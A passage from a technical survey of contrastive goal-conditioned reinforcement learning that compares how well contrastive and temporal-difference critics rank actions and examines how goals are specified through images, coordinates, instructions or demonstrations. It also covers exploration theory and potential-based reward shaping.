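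*Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* tests this on a problem where every value can be calculated exactly. An agent makes one move on a two-dimensional plane, and the value of the move is the negative of the distance left to the goal. The recorded moves are at most 0.40 long, and the test goals are at most 0.24 away. The agent picks its move from a pool of 256 candidates, 71 per cent of which are longer than any recorded move. The table shows the average regret, which is how much farther from the goal the agent ends up than if it had made the best move in the pool.

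| Method of choosing | Regret | Choices longer than any recorded move (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference critic | 0.078 | 1 |
| Cosine | 0.644 | 60 |
| Inner product | 0.978 | 94 |
| Random candidate | 0.570 | 71 |

As the pool grew, the contrastive critics selected moves with higher scores and lower values. The inner product did much worse than random choice. Even standing still would have given a regret of at most 0.24. (The cosine result varied so much between training runs that it is hard to distinguish from random choice.)

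The comparison puts contrastive critics at a greater disadvantage than it appears to. The temporal-difference critic learned from the problem's reward, minus the remaining distance, which is also what the test measures. The contrastive critics learned from the goal recorded alongside each move. Half of the recorded moves pointed towards their goal but had a random length, and the other half had a random direction and length. A contrastive critic could learn from these data which direction suits a goal, but not how far to go. According to the study, an optimal contrastive score would rank the candidates correctly, but nothing in the data favours a move that lands on the goal over one that goes past it. In theory, a contrastive critic also estimates the value of the data-collecting policy, which is different from the value used in the test.

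These objections do not explain why the regret was so large. Any move in the right direction with a length found in the data would have had a regret of at most 0.40. The inner product did far worse because it gave high scores to moves unlike any in the data, where the loss does not constrain it. The theory does not cover such moves, so this result does not contradict it, but it is a practical problem for anyone who generates candidate moves without keeping them close to the data.

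### Ranking actions in a maze

The researchers also compared actions in PointMaze, where a point moves through a two-dimensional maze. A diffusion model trained to imitate the recorded actions generated the candidates, so extrapolation was much less of a concern. Every critic ranked the same 64 candidates for each state and goal pair.

The true values were unknown, so the researchers used the average of three separately trained implicit Q-learning critics as a reference. They accepted a task only if the three critics agreed well and, in enough cases, the candidates' values differed by clearly more than the critics disagreed. Only PointMaze passed, and even there the reference could reliably distinguish the candidates in only 688 of 1,500 cases.

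In those cases, the rank correlation with the reference was 0.90 for the temporal-difference critic, 0.41 for the inner product and 0.23 for the cosine. A correlation of 0.41 means that the inner product orders about 70 per cent of pairs of actions correctly. The action with the highest inner product achieved about a third of the possible improvement over the average candidate, compared with 96 per cent for the action rated highest by the temporal-difference critic. The action with the highest cosine was worse than the average candidate. The cosine's limited range probably doesn't fully explain this, since training used a temperature of 0.1.

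Better retrieval was not associated with better action ordering. When the researchers replaced the random states with more confusing ones from trajectories that passed close to the agent's position, retrieval in PointMaze fell to 0.67 for the inner product and to 0.51, no better than guessing, for the temporal-difference critic.

The gap between 0.41 and 0.90 probably overstates the contrastive critic's errors. The temporal-difference critic uses the same training method as the reference, so the two may share errors. The reference also favours the best behaviour found in the data, whereas the contrastive score describes average behaviour, so even a perfect contrastive critic might not reach a correlation of 1.

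To compare the critics without a reference, the researchers returned the simulator to 102 recorded situations, executed each critic's chosen action, and then let the same policy continue towards the goal. An agent that arrived at step $T$ received $\gamma^T$, with $\gamma = 0.99$. Compared with a randomly chosen candidate action, the temporal-difference critic's choice improved this return by 0.012 and the inner product's by 0.007. The cosine's choice made no clear difference. The gap of 0.005 between the first two was within the margin of error.

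A gain of 0.012 means arriving roughly one or two steps earlier. A single action can hardly achieve more than that when a competent policy takes over immediately afterwards. The effects might add up if a critic chose every action, but this test did not measure that. In the two harder mazes, where a four-legged robot or a humanoid must walk to the goal, no critic's choices were detectably better than random ones.

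### Training method or network design

The temporal-difference critic learns from a different target than the contrastive critics, and it processes the state, action and goal together in one network instead of using separate encoders. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* varies these two differences separately in PointMaze. The table shows the rank correlation with the reference.

| Training | Inner product of two encoders | One joint network |
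|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Temporal-difference | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The training method affected the correlation more than the network did. Changing the method raised the correlation by 0.29 with separate encoders and by 0.44 with a joint network, while changing the network raised it by 0.05 with one training method and 0.20 with the other. The comparison is imperfect because the joint contrastive network used 127 negatives per anchor instead of 1,023, and any bias in the reference favours the lower row. Still, the lower-left result shows that an inner product can represent a better ordering than contrastive training produced.

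Another experiment gave one model two outputs, a cosine trained to retrieve goals and a value trained by temporal differences. With separate encoders, retrieval stayed above 0.96 in all three mazes, and the value output's progress correlation was between 0.59 and 0.79. When the outputs shared an encoder, the progress correlation in the humanoid maze fell to 0.16. One model can therefore produce both a useful cosine and a useful value, but sharing an encoder can make the value less accurate as a measure of progress. The experiment used one training run per version and did not test action ordering.

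### Success in reaching goals

Policies trained with contrastive critics perform much better than these rankings suggest. The 2022 agents were competitive with more complex methods, although they could be fragile. When Eysenbach and colleagues changed the colour of a table from white to yellow, the success rate of an agent that relied on camera images to push objects fell from 78 per cent to zero. Changing the colour of the object made little difference. In another pushing task, attaching the camera to the moving arm reduced success from 75 to about 35 per cent, partly because a wall hid the object at the start.

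Bortkiewicz and colleagues later compared contrastive training with five other methods on eight simulated tasks, using 50 million steps of experience. They counted an episode as a success if the agent came close to the goal even once. Contrastive training had the highest success rate on most of the tasks. Its success rate was low on the hardest ones, and after 300 million steps it remained around 40 per cent in a large maze and on a task where a four-legged robot pushes a ball. As in their comparison of losses, they mostly used a distance as the score instead of an inner product.

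### Do the vectors contain distances?

Eysenbach and colleagues also examined the vectors directly. They trained an agent on images of a maze with nine rooms, then fitted a linear regression to predict the shortest-path distance to the goal from $\phi(s,a)$. Because of the walls, this distance differs from the straight-line distance. The contrastive vectors gave a lower error on new data than vectors from an untrained network or from a standard method with relabelled goals.

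The theory explains why a linear regression might work. If the recorded agent always takes a shortest path of $k$ steps to a fixed goal and then stays there, the occupancy is $\gamma^{k-1}$, so the optimal score is

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = (k-1)\log\gamma - \log p(g)$$

For that goal, the distance is a linear function of $\phi(s,a)$, with weights given by the goal's vector $\psi(g)$. The regression's weights were instead fitted to the true distances, so the regression shows that the encoder captured information about the route, but not that the score combines this information correctly. Real recordings also include detours, which weaken the link between occupancy and shortest-path distance.

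### Deeper networks

Wang and Bortkiewicz found a clearer sign that a network's size affects how well its scores reflect routes. In one maze, the agent had to start by moving away from the goal to get round a wall. A critic with 4 layers gave high scores near the start because the goal was close in a straight line, while one with 64 layers gave them along the corridor leading to the goal. This comparison comes from plots of a single maze, but it matches the improvement in behaviour.

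Increasing the networks' depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied the time spent at the goal by 2 to 5 in manipulation tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 in some humanoid tasks. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so where the increase was more than fiftyfold, the 4-layer agent had spent fewer than 20 steps at the goal. The improvement often came in jumps. A humanoid with 4-layer networks fell or threw itself towards the target, while a humanoid with 16-layer networks walked upright. Doubling the depth to 8 layers helped more than making the layers eight times wider.

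Wang and Bortkiewicz tested whether deeper networks do better only because they explore more and so collect better data. They trained a deep and a shallow network on the same experience, collected by a third network. When the collector was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three environments, so depth helped it make better use of the same data. When the collector was shallow, both learners did poorly, so depth also helped by providing better data.

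Deeper networks also generalised to more distant goals. In a U-shaped maze, the researchers trained agents only on starts and goals up to 3 units apart, then tested them on goals up to about 6 units away. Agents with 4 layers reached only the nearest test goals, while those with 64 layers sometimes reached the farthest.

In preliminary tests on fixed datasets, Wang and Bortkiewicz found little evidence that greater depth helped, and 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate. Giving the critic more information can provide some of the same benefit as depth. In one of the hardest mazes, Korniak and colleagues found that a 2-layer network given three actions at a time matched an ordinary 16-layer network.

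### How an imprecise critic can train a good policy

How much a critic's errors matter depends on how the agent uses its scores. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) trained critics on recordings of a four-legged robot in a large maze and derived policies from them in three ways. The first copied recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. The second drew candidate actions from an imitation policy and took the highest-scoring one. The third adjusted the policy to increase the score, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. The table shows average performance over datasets of different sizes.

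| Critic | Weighted copying | Best candidate | Raising the score, with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 37 | 51 | 58 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 51 | 58 | 58 |

With the third method, the contrastive critic was as useful as the temporal-difference one. Choosing the best candidate also worked reasonably well here, unlike in the problem on a plane, probably because the imitation policy proposed actions similar to the recorded ones. The penalty is also meant to keep the policy away from actions whose scores are mostly guesswork. A policy network may also be less able than a search to exploit isolated errors in the scores, since it uses one set of parameters to produce actions for many states and goals.

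Agents that collect their own data have another safeguard. If the critic overrates an action, the agent tries it and records what happens next. If the action rarely leads to the goal, the next round of training lowers its score. A critic trained on a fixed dataset does not get this correction.

Agents can also recover from many mistakes, so a high success rate is compatible with many errors in the critic's ranking of actions. Suppose an agent is 50 steps from its goal in a corridor, and its critic ranks the correct direction higher 70 per cent of the time, about the accuracy measured for pairs of actions in PointMaze. If each wrong choice moves it one step back, the agent advances 0.4 steps per move on average and arrives after about 125 moves, two and a half times as many as necessary. It would still succeed in almost every 1,000-step episode.

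This tolerance disappears when mistakes are irreversible. If the route instead had ten points where a wrong choice led to a dead end, an agent with the same 70 per cent accuracy would reach the goal only 3 per cent of the time.

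## Specifying a goal through the representation

A user gives a contrastive agent its goal by passing an input through the encoder $\psi$. The input can be a complete state, a few coordinates, a sentence, or someone else's demonstration. Even with a perfect critic, the agent would pursue the event that the input represents, which may be narrower or broader than what the user had in mind.

### Complete states and images

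If the input is a complete state, the occupancy counts only time spent in exactly that state. Suppose a user photographs a cup on a mat, with a cloth in the corner of the table. One action puts the cup on the mat for 90 per cent of the discounted future but drags the cloth out of the corner. Another leaves the cloth in place but puts the cup on the mat for only 30 per cent. The photographed state has an occupancy of 0 after the first action and 0.3 after the second, so the optimal score is higher for the second, even if the user only cared about the cup.

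Trained networks are less strict, but it is hard to predict which details they will ignore. The camera-based agent described earlier no longer succeeded after the researchers recoloured its white table. The table's colour was not part of the intended goal, but all the training images showed a white table, so the loss never penalised the network for relying on it. The new colour also changed the agent's view of its current state, so the failure may not have come from the goal encoder.

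### Selected coordinates

A designer can leave irrelevant details out by training $\psi$ only on selected coordinates, such as the position of the cup. Every state with the right coordinates then counts as the goal. For a set of states $C$, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{p(C \mid s,a)}{p(C)} = \sum_{g\in C}\frac{p(g)}{p(C)}\cdot\frac{p(g \mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

which is the average of the members' ratios, weighted by how common each member is. In the running example, let the goal be "anywhere except the dead end", which covers G and W. Its occupancy is 0.5 after "short" and 1 after "long", and its marginal is 0.75, so the scores are −0.41 and 0.29.

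The agent can do anything with the coordinates that the goal leaves out, so the robots described earlier could run through their goal or fall over when they reached it.

Averaging the vectors of several complete states has a different effect. The inner product with the average vector is the average of the scores, and the scores are logarithms, so the agent maximises the product of the occupancies instead of their sum. Suppose one action has an occupancy of 0.9 for the first of two goals and 0.01 for the second, and another action has 0.3 for each. If reaching either goal is enough, the agent should take the first action, which spends 91 per cent of its future at one of them. But the second action scores higher with the average vector, because $0.3 \times 0.3$ is ten times $0.9 \times 0.01$.

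*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests such a combined vector in a small maze with two goals. The agent reached both about equally often, and in many episodes it went back and forth between them. This fits an objective that favours keeping both goals within reach.

### A sentence as the goal

*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses written instructions as goals for a robot model with about four billion parameters. The encoder $\psi$ receives only the instruction $l$, and $\phi$ receives only the camera images, the robot's joint positions and a short sequence of actions.

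Ordinary contrastive training gets its sense of time from the random choice of a future state. An instruction stays the same throughout a recording, so there is nothing to choose. Zhang and colleagues weight the recorded moments instead. For each instruction in a batch, the network has to pick out the state-action pairs that belong to it, and the target share of pair $j$ is

$$q_j = \frac{\gamma^{T_j-t_j}}{\sum_{i}\gamma^{T_i-t_i}}$$

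where $t_j$ is the time of the pair, $T_j$ is the length of its recording, and the sum runs over all pairs in the batch with that instruction. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.995$, a moment 138 steps before the end has half the weight of the final moment.

By their theorem, the optimal score is $\log Q_l(s,a) + C(l)$, where $Q_l$ is the discounted occupancy of the completed task and $C(l)$ depends only on the instruction. The proof starts from the fact that the loss is lowest when the predicted shares equal the targets. Taking logarithms then gives a score of $(T-t)\log\gamma$ plus a constant. If every demonstration first reaches the goal at its last step, the occupancy is $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T-t}$, whose logarithm differs from that score only by a constant.

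The instruction therefore stands for whatever happens at the end of recordings with that label. In one of the robot tasks, the arm puts down a teacup and then returns to roughly its starting pose, so completing the task includes the return.

The theorem also assumes that the demonstrations always succeed. If someone recorded both actions in the running example and threw away the failures, "short" would score higher than "long", as it did earlier when the buffer left out failures.

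When the same move occurs under several instructions, its score for each one includes the logarithm of that instruction's share of the move's occurrences. If reaching for a cup begins "serve tea" and "stack cups" equally often, its score for "serve tea" is 0.69 lower than that of an equally useful move that occurs only when serving tea. This resembles the earlier problem with commanded goals, although camera images from different tasks may rarely be similar enough for the effect to matter.

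### Results with instructions

Zhang and colleagues train the main network on the contrastive loss together with imitation and question-answering, then attach a separate module that learns to choose actions by imitating demonstrations. Because the robot does not choose actions by their score, the success rates measure whether contrastive training improves the network's features, not how well a robot would do if it chose actions that way.

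To isolate the effect, the researchers trained a second model in the same way but without the contrastive loss. Both models learned from the same demonstrations of simulated tasks, and the researchers then tested them on altered versions of those tasks. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Test | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 97.8 | 98.4 |
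| Different starting pose of the robot | 56.1 | 72.4 |
| Sensor noise | 72.3 | 81.3 |
| Different-looking objects | 84.5 | 82.3 |
| Swapped object positions | 13.8 | 24.3 |
| New instruction in a familiar scene | 20.1 | 31.5 |

The benefit was largest where the robot could not just repeat a demonstration. With new instructions, success rose from 34 to 62 per cent on one group of tasks but fell from 10 to 9 per cent on another.

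On a real two-armed robot, the model succeeded in 74 per cent of trials in which a new instruction recombined familiar steps, compared with 35 per cent for $\pi_{0.5}$, a strong existing robot model. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because the models also differ in architecture and training data, and the new model's data included recordings from the same type of robot.

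Zhang and colleagues also plotted the score during one demonstration in which the robot packs a pair of shoes. Under the correct instruction, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.57. Under an instruction that named objects missing from the scene, it stayed between 0.04 and 0.20. The theorem predicts a straight line, because each step brings the end one step closer. The actual curve had peaks when the robot grasped or placed a shoe and rose most as the lid closed, so the score tracked progress but not simply the number of steps left. The theorem also doesn't explain the gap between the two instructions, because $C(l)$ can be any number. The gap probably comes from a second loss, which trains the network to pick the right instruction for each state-action pair.

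### Inferring the goal from a demonstration

Users can also demonstrate what they want, and the agent must then infer the goal. The place where a demonstrator spends the most time is not always the best guess. Suppose someone who wants either G or W takes "long" in the running example. They will spend nine times as much discounted time at G as at W, but W can still be the better guess, because "short" also leads to G and only "long" leads to W.

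Suppose people choose each action with a probability proportional to its value. Someone who wants G then takes "long" with probability $0.9/(0.9+0.5) = 0.64$, and someone who wants W always takes it. If both goals were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives W a probability of 61 per cent after seeing "long". The two choice probabilities, 0.64 and 1, are half of the ratios 1.29 and 2 that the contrastive score estimates, because the ratios divide by the average of the two actions' occupancies (the marginal) rather than their sum. Dividing by the marginal corrects for how easily a goal comes about anyway.

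Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, apply the same principle to a whole trajectory $\tau$:

$$p(g \mid \tau) \;\propto\; p(g)\,\frac{\exp\big(\sum_t r_g(s_t,a_t)\big)}{Z_g}$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for reaching $g$, and $Z_g$ sums the exponential term over all possible trajectories, weighted by how likely the environment makes each one. A demonstration is strong evidence for a goal only if it earns more reward for that goal than most trajectories do.

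$Z_g$ is difficult to compute, so the method avoids computing it. The agent uses contrastive training to practise reaching goals that it sets itself, and a separate network learns to predict the commanded goal from the recorded attempt. Because its training data include attempts at both easy and hard goals, the network learns the correction from examples. At test time, the network infers a goal from one demonstration, and the agent pursues that goal.

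Wantlin and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the right distribution over goals. They also prove that a method based on Touati and Ollivier's representations can imitate the wrong policy, because it infers the reward from the states visited without accounting for $Z_g$. In simulated goal-reaching tasks, their agent earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than that method. When goals could include the speed and rotation of a four-legged robot's body, their agent was also better at imitating a robot that had learned to run, jump or flip from ordinary rewards.

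The guarantee assumes that the demonstrator behaves as the trained agent would when pursuing the same goal. The goal-reaching experiments largely met this condition because the demonstrators were also contrastive agents. A person who avoids a staircase because of a bad knee might mislead a network trained only on attempts by an undamaged robot.

### Goals with little data

*ViSA* tries to improve the estimates for goals that the agent rarely reaches by drawing, for each future state $v$ in a batch, another state $w$ from the same episode, usually from near its end. With $x$ as the anchor, the method relies on an identity for mutual information:

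$$I(x;v) = I(x;(v,w)) - I(x;w \mid v)$$

Ordinary contrastive training maximises a lower bound on the left-hand side. The new method estimates the right-hand side, so the extra states should affect how well the network learns but not its learning target.

A robot hand trained this way turned a real valve to the requested angle in about 60 per cent of attempts, roughly 1.5 times the rate for ordinary contrastive training. The subtraction seems necessary, because in simulation a version that maximised only the first term on the right did worse than ordinary training. A version that took the extra states from unrelated episodes also did worse, and raising $\gamma$ to include more distant states did not help. Every added state comes from a recorded episode, so the method cannot help with a goal that the agent has never reached.

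### Goals the agent has never reached

If a goal never appears in the data, $p(g \mid s,a)$ and $p(g)$ are both zero there, so their ratio is undefined and the score is extrapolated from other states.

One might expect an agent following such a score to wander aimlessly. But in single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning, where the agent pursues one difficult goal from the start, robots learn useful skills before they first reach it. Bastankhah and colleagues explain this by assuming that training makes the vector of a state-action pair equal to the average vector of its future states:

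$$\phi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s_f\sim p(s_f \mid s,a)}\big[\psi(s_f)\big]$$

Taking the inner product of both sides with $\psi(g)$ gives their first theorem:

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_k)^{\top}\psi(g)\big]$$

The agent therefore acts as if it received a reward at every step for being in a state whose vector resembles the goal's. This holds even if the score poorly estimates the chance of reaching the goal.

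The assumption is strong. Their algorithm scales every vector to length 1, and the average of different unit vectors is always shorter than 1, so the two sides can be exactly equal only if all the futures of an anchor have the same vector. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that this happens when the recorded trajectories share no states; for other data, the theorem is an approximation. They also show that the two sides are approximately proportional if the vectors are high-dimensional and spread evenly over the sphere, which is enough to preserve the ranking of actions.

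### How failure drives exploration

The second theorem describes how the similarity changes before the goal is found. At the start of training, all states have similar vectors, so they all resemble the goal. In the theorem, each state's vector begins as the same multiple of $\psi(g)$ plus random noise, and $\psi(g)$ stays fixed.

The shared part does not help the network distinguish positives from negatives, so the gradient does not change it and only lengthens the other parts. Scaling the vector back to length 1 then shrinks the shared part. For example, a vector might have a shared part of 0.9 and a remainder of 0.44. If an update increases the remainder to 0.6, the length becomes 1.08, and rescaling reduces the shared part to 0.83. Repeated updates reduce it to zero.

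Places the agent has searched without success become less attractive, and it moves on to others that still resemble the goal. Once it finds the goal, the goal becomes a positive example for the states on the way there, and their similarity to it rises. Bastankhah and colleagues observed this rise in experiments but did not prove it must happen. In the theorem's setting, the earlier decline in similarity depends entirely on rescaling the vectors, so the explanation does not carry over directly to the 2022 algorithm, which does not constrain their lengths.

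To check whether the effect requires neural networks, the researchers used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. They gave the agent the rules and stored a separate vector of 16 numbers for each position. Before the agent solved the puzzle, the positions it visited most often became the least similar to the goal, and afterwards the relation reversed. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a table with a separate number for each pair of positions, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. This is probably because changing a position's vector changes its similarity to every other position, including an unvisited goal, while changing a table entry affects only one pair.

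The choice of data also affects the similarities. In a maze with four rooms, when an agent pursued random goals, the similarity of places it had searched did not fall to zero, and the agent often got stuck in small areas where the similarity was slightly higher. When it instead pursued a single goal that did not exist, it explored the whole maze. The similarity was then about zero everywhere, and the agent moved at random, with no indication in the final scores that the goal was impossible.

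### Changing what resembles the goal

Bastankhah and colleagues tested their account by editing the vectors directly. When they gave a patch of the maze the same vector as the goal, the agent often made a detour through it, even in episodes where it went on to reach the real goal.

The opposite change served as a safety measure. When the vectors of all the states in one room were set to $-\psi(g)$, the agent systematically avoided the room and found other routes, both during training and afterwards. A designer could mark dangerous areas this way without writing a reward function, if the dangerous states are known in advance.

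According to the first theorem, however, the edit imposes a penalty but does not forbid anything. Similarity ranges from −1 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, crossing the room in five steps at similarity −1 and then staying at the goal at similarity 1 gives a discounted return of about 90. A detour of 100 steps at similarity 0 before the same stay gives about 37. An agent that maximised this reward would therefore take such a shortcut if the room offered one.

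### Value or reward

Under this theorem, the similarity of two states, $\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$, acts as a reward, and the contrastive score $\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$ is the corresponding value. The two are easy to confuse. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that uses the score as its reward at each step counts the same future rewards many times, because the score already adds them up.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent is in a state near the goal with a score of 0.5. If it waits there forever, it collects $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$. If it moves to the goal, which has a score of 1 and ends the episode, it collects only $0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.4$, so it does better by waiting than by reaching the goal.

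Negative scores cause the opposite problem. With a batch of 256, the binary loss lowers every score by about 5.5, so most steps would give the agent a negative reward. The agent could then maximize its return by ending the episode as soon as possible, even by falling over.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, solves both problems by paying for changes in the score. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the score of a state for the chosen goal, and let $r$ be a reward for actually reaching it. The agent receives

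$$r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for moving from $s$ to $s'$. When we add up the discounted payments over an episode, each $\gamma\Phi(s')$ cancels the $-\Phi(s')$ of the next step. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ is left, where $s_0$ is the starting state, and this is the same whatever the agent does. The formula requires $\Phi$ to be zero wherever an episode ends.

In the example, waiting now gives a reward of $0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = -0.05$ per step, or −0.5 in total. Moving on gives −0.5 in shaping reward, plus a reward of 1 at the goal one step later, which is worth 0.9 after discounting. The total is 0.4, so moving on is better. The agent still gets immediate feedback, because a step that raises the score from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a reward of 0.13. It cannot gain by going back and forth, because the return step gives −0.25.

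This solution requires someone to supply $r$, which is some of the work that contrastive training was meant to avoid. Without $r$, every course of action has the same total.

### How accurate a goal description needs to be

Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, tested how much a better description of the goal helps. They used the dual representations described earlier, which describe a goal by its distances from other states. In mazes without random transitions, they could calculate these distances exactly. They gave the policy either the exact distances from up to 256 landmarks or the usual learned approximation, and kept everything else the same.

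With goal-conditioned implicit value learning, a temporal-difference method, the exact version succeeded 48 per cent of the time on average over five tasks, and the learned version 51 per cent. With contrastive training, the exact version averaged 68 per cent over four tasks, and the learned version 63 per cent. Most of that difference came from one small maze, where the exact version succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the learned version 38 per cent. On the other three tasks, the difference was within the margin of error.

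Sakib and colleagues then added noise to the exact distances. At the highest noise level, the description ranked distant goals in roughly the reverse of their true order, yet success in a large maze fell by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, within the margin of error. Changing the description of the agent's position had a much larger effect. Adding 256 random wave-like functions of its coordinates raised the success of implicit value learning in the same maze from 32 to 84 per cent.

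In these experiments, the description is only an input to networks that learn their own values. Such networks may need little more than a different code for each goal, which even the noisy distances provide. The results therefore do not imply that errors in the contrastive score are harmless when the agent uses it to choose actions. The experiments also used mazes in which the goal is a known position. A photograph does not specify which of its details the user wants, and more accurate distances would not resolve that ambiguity.
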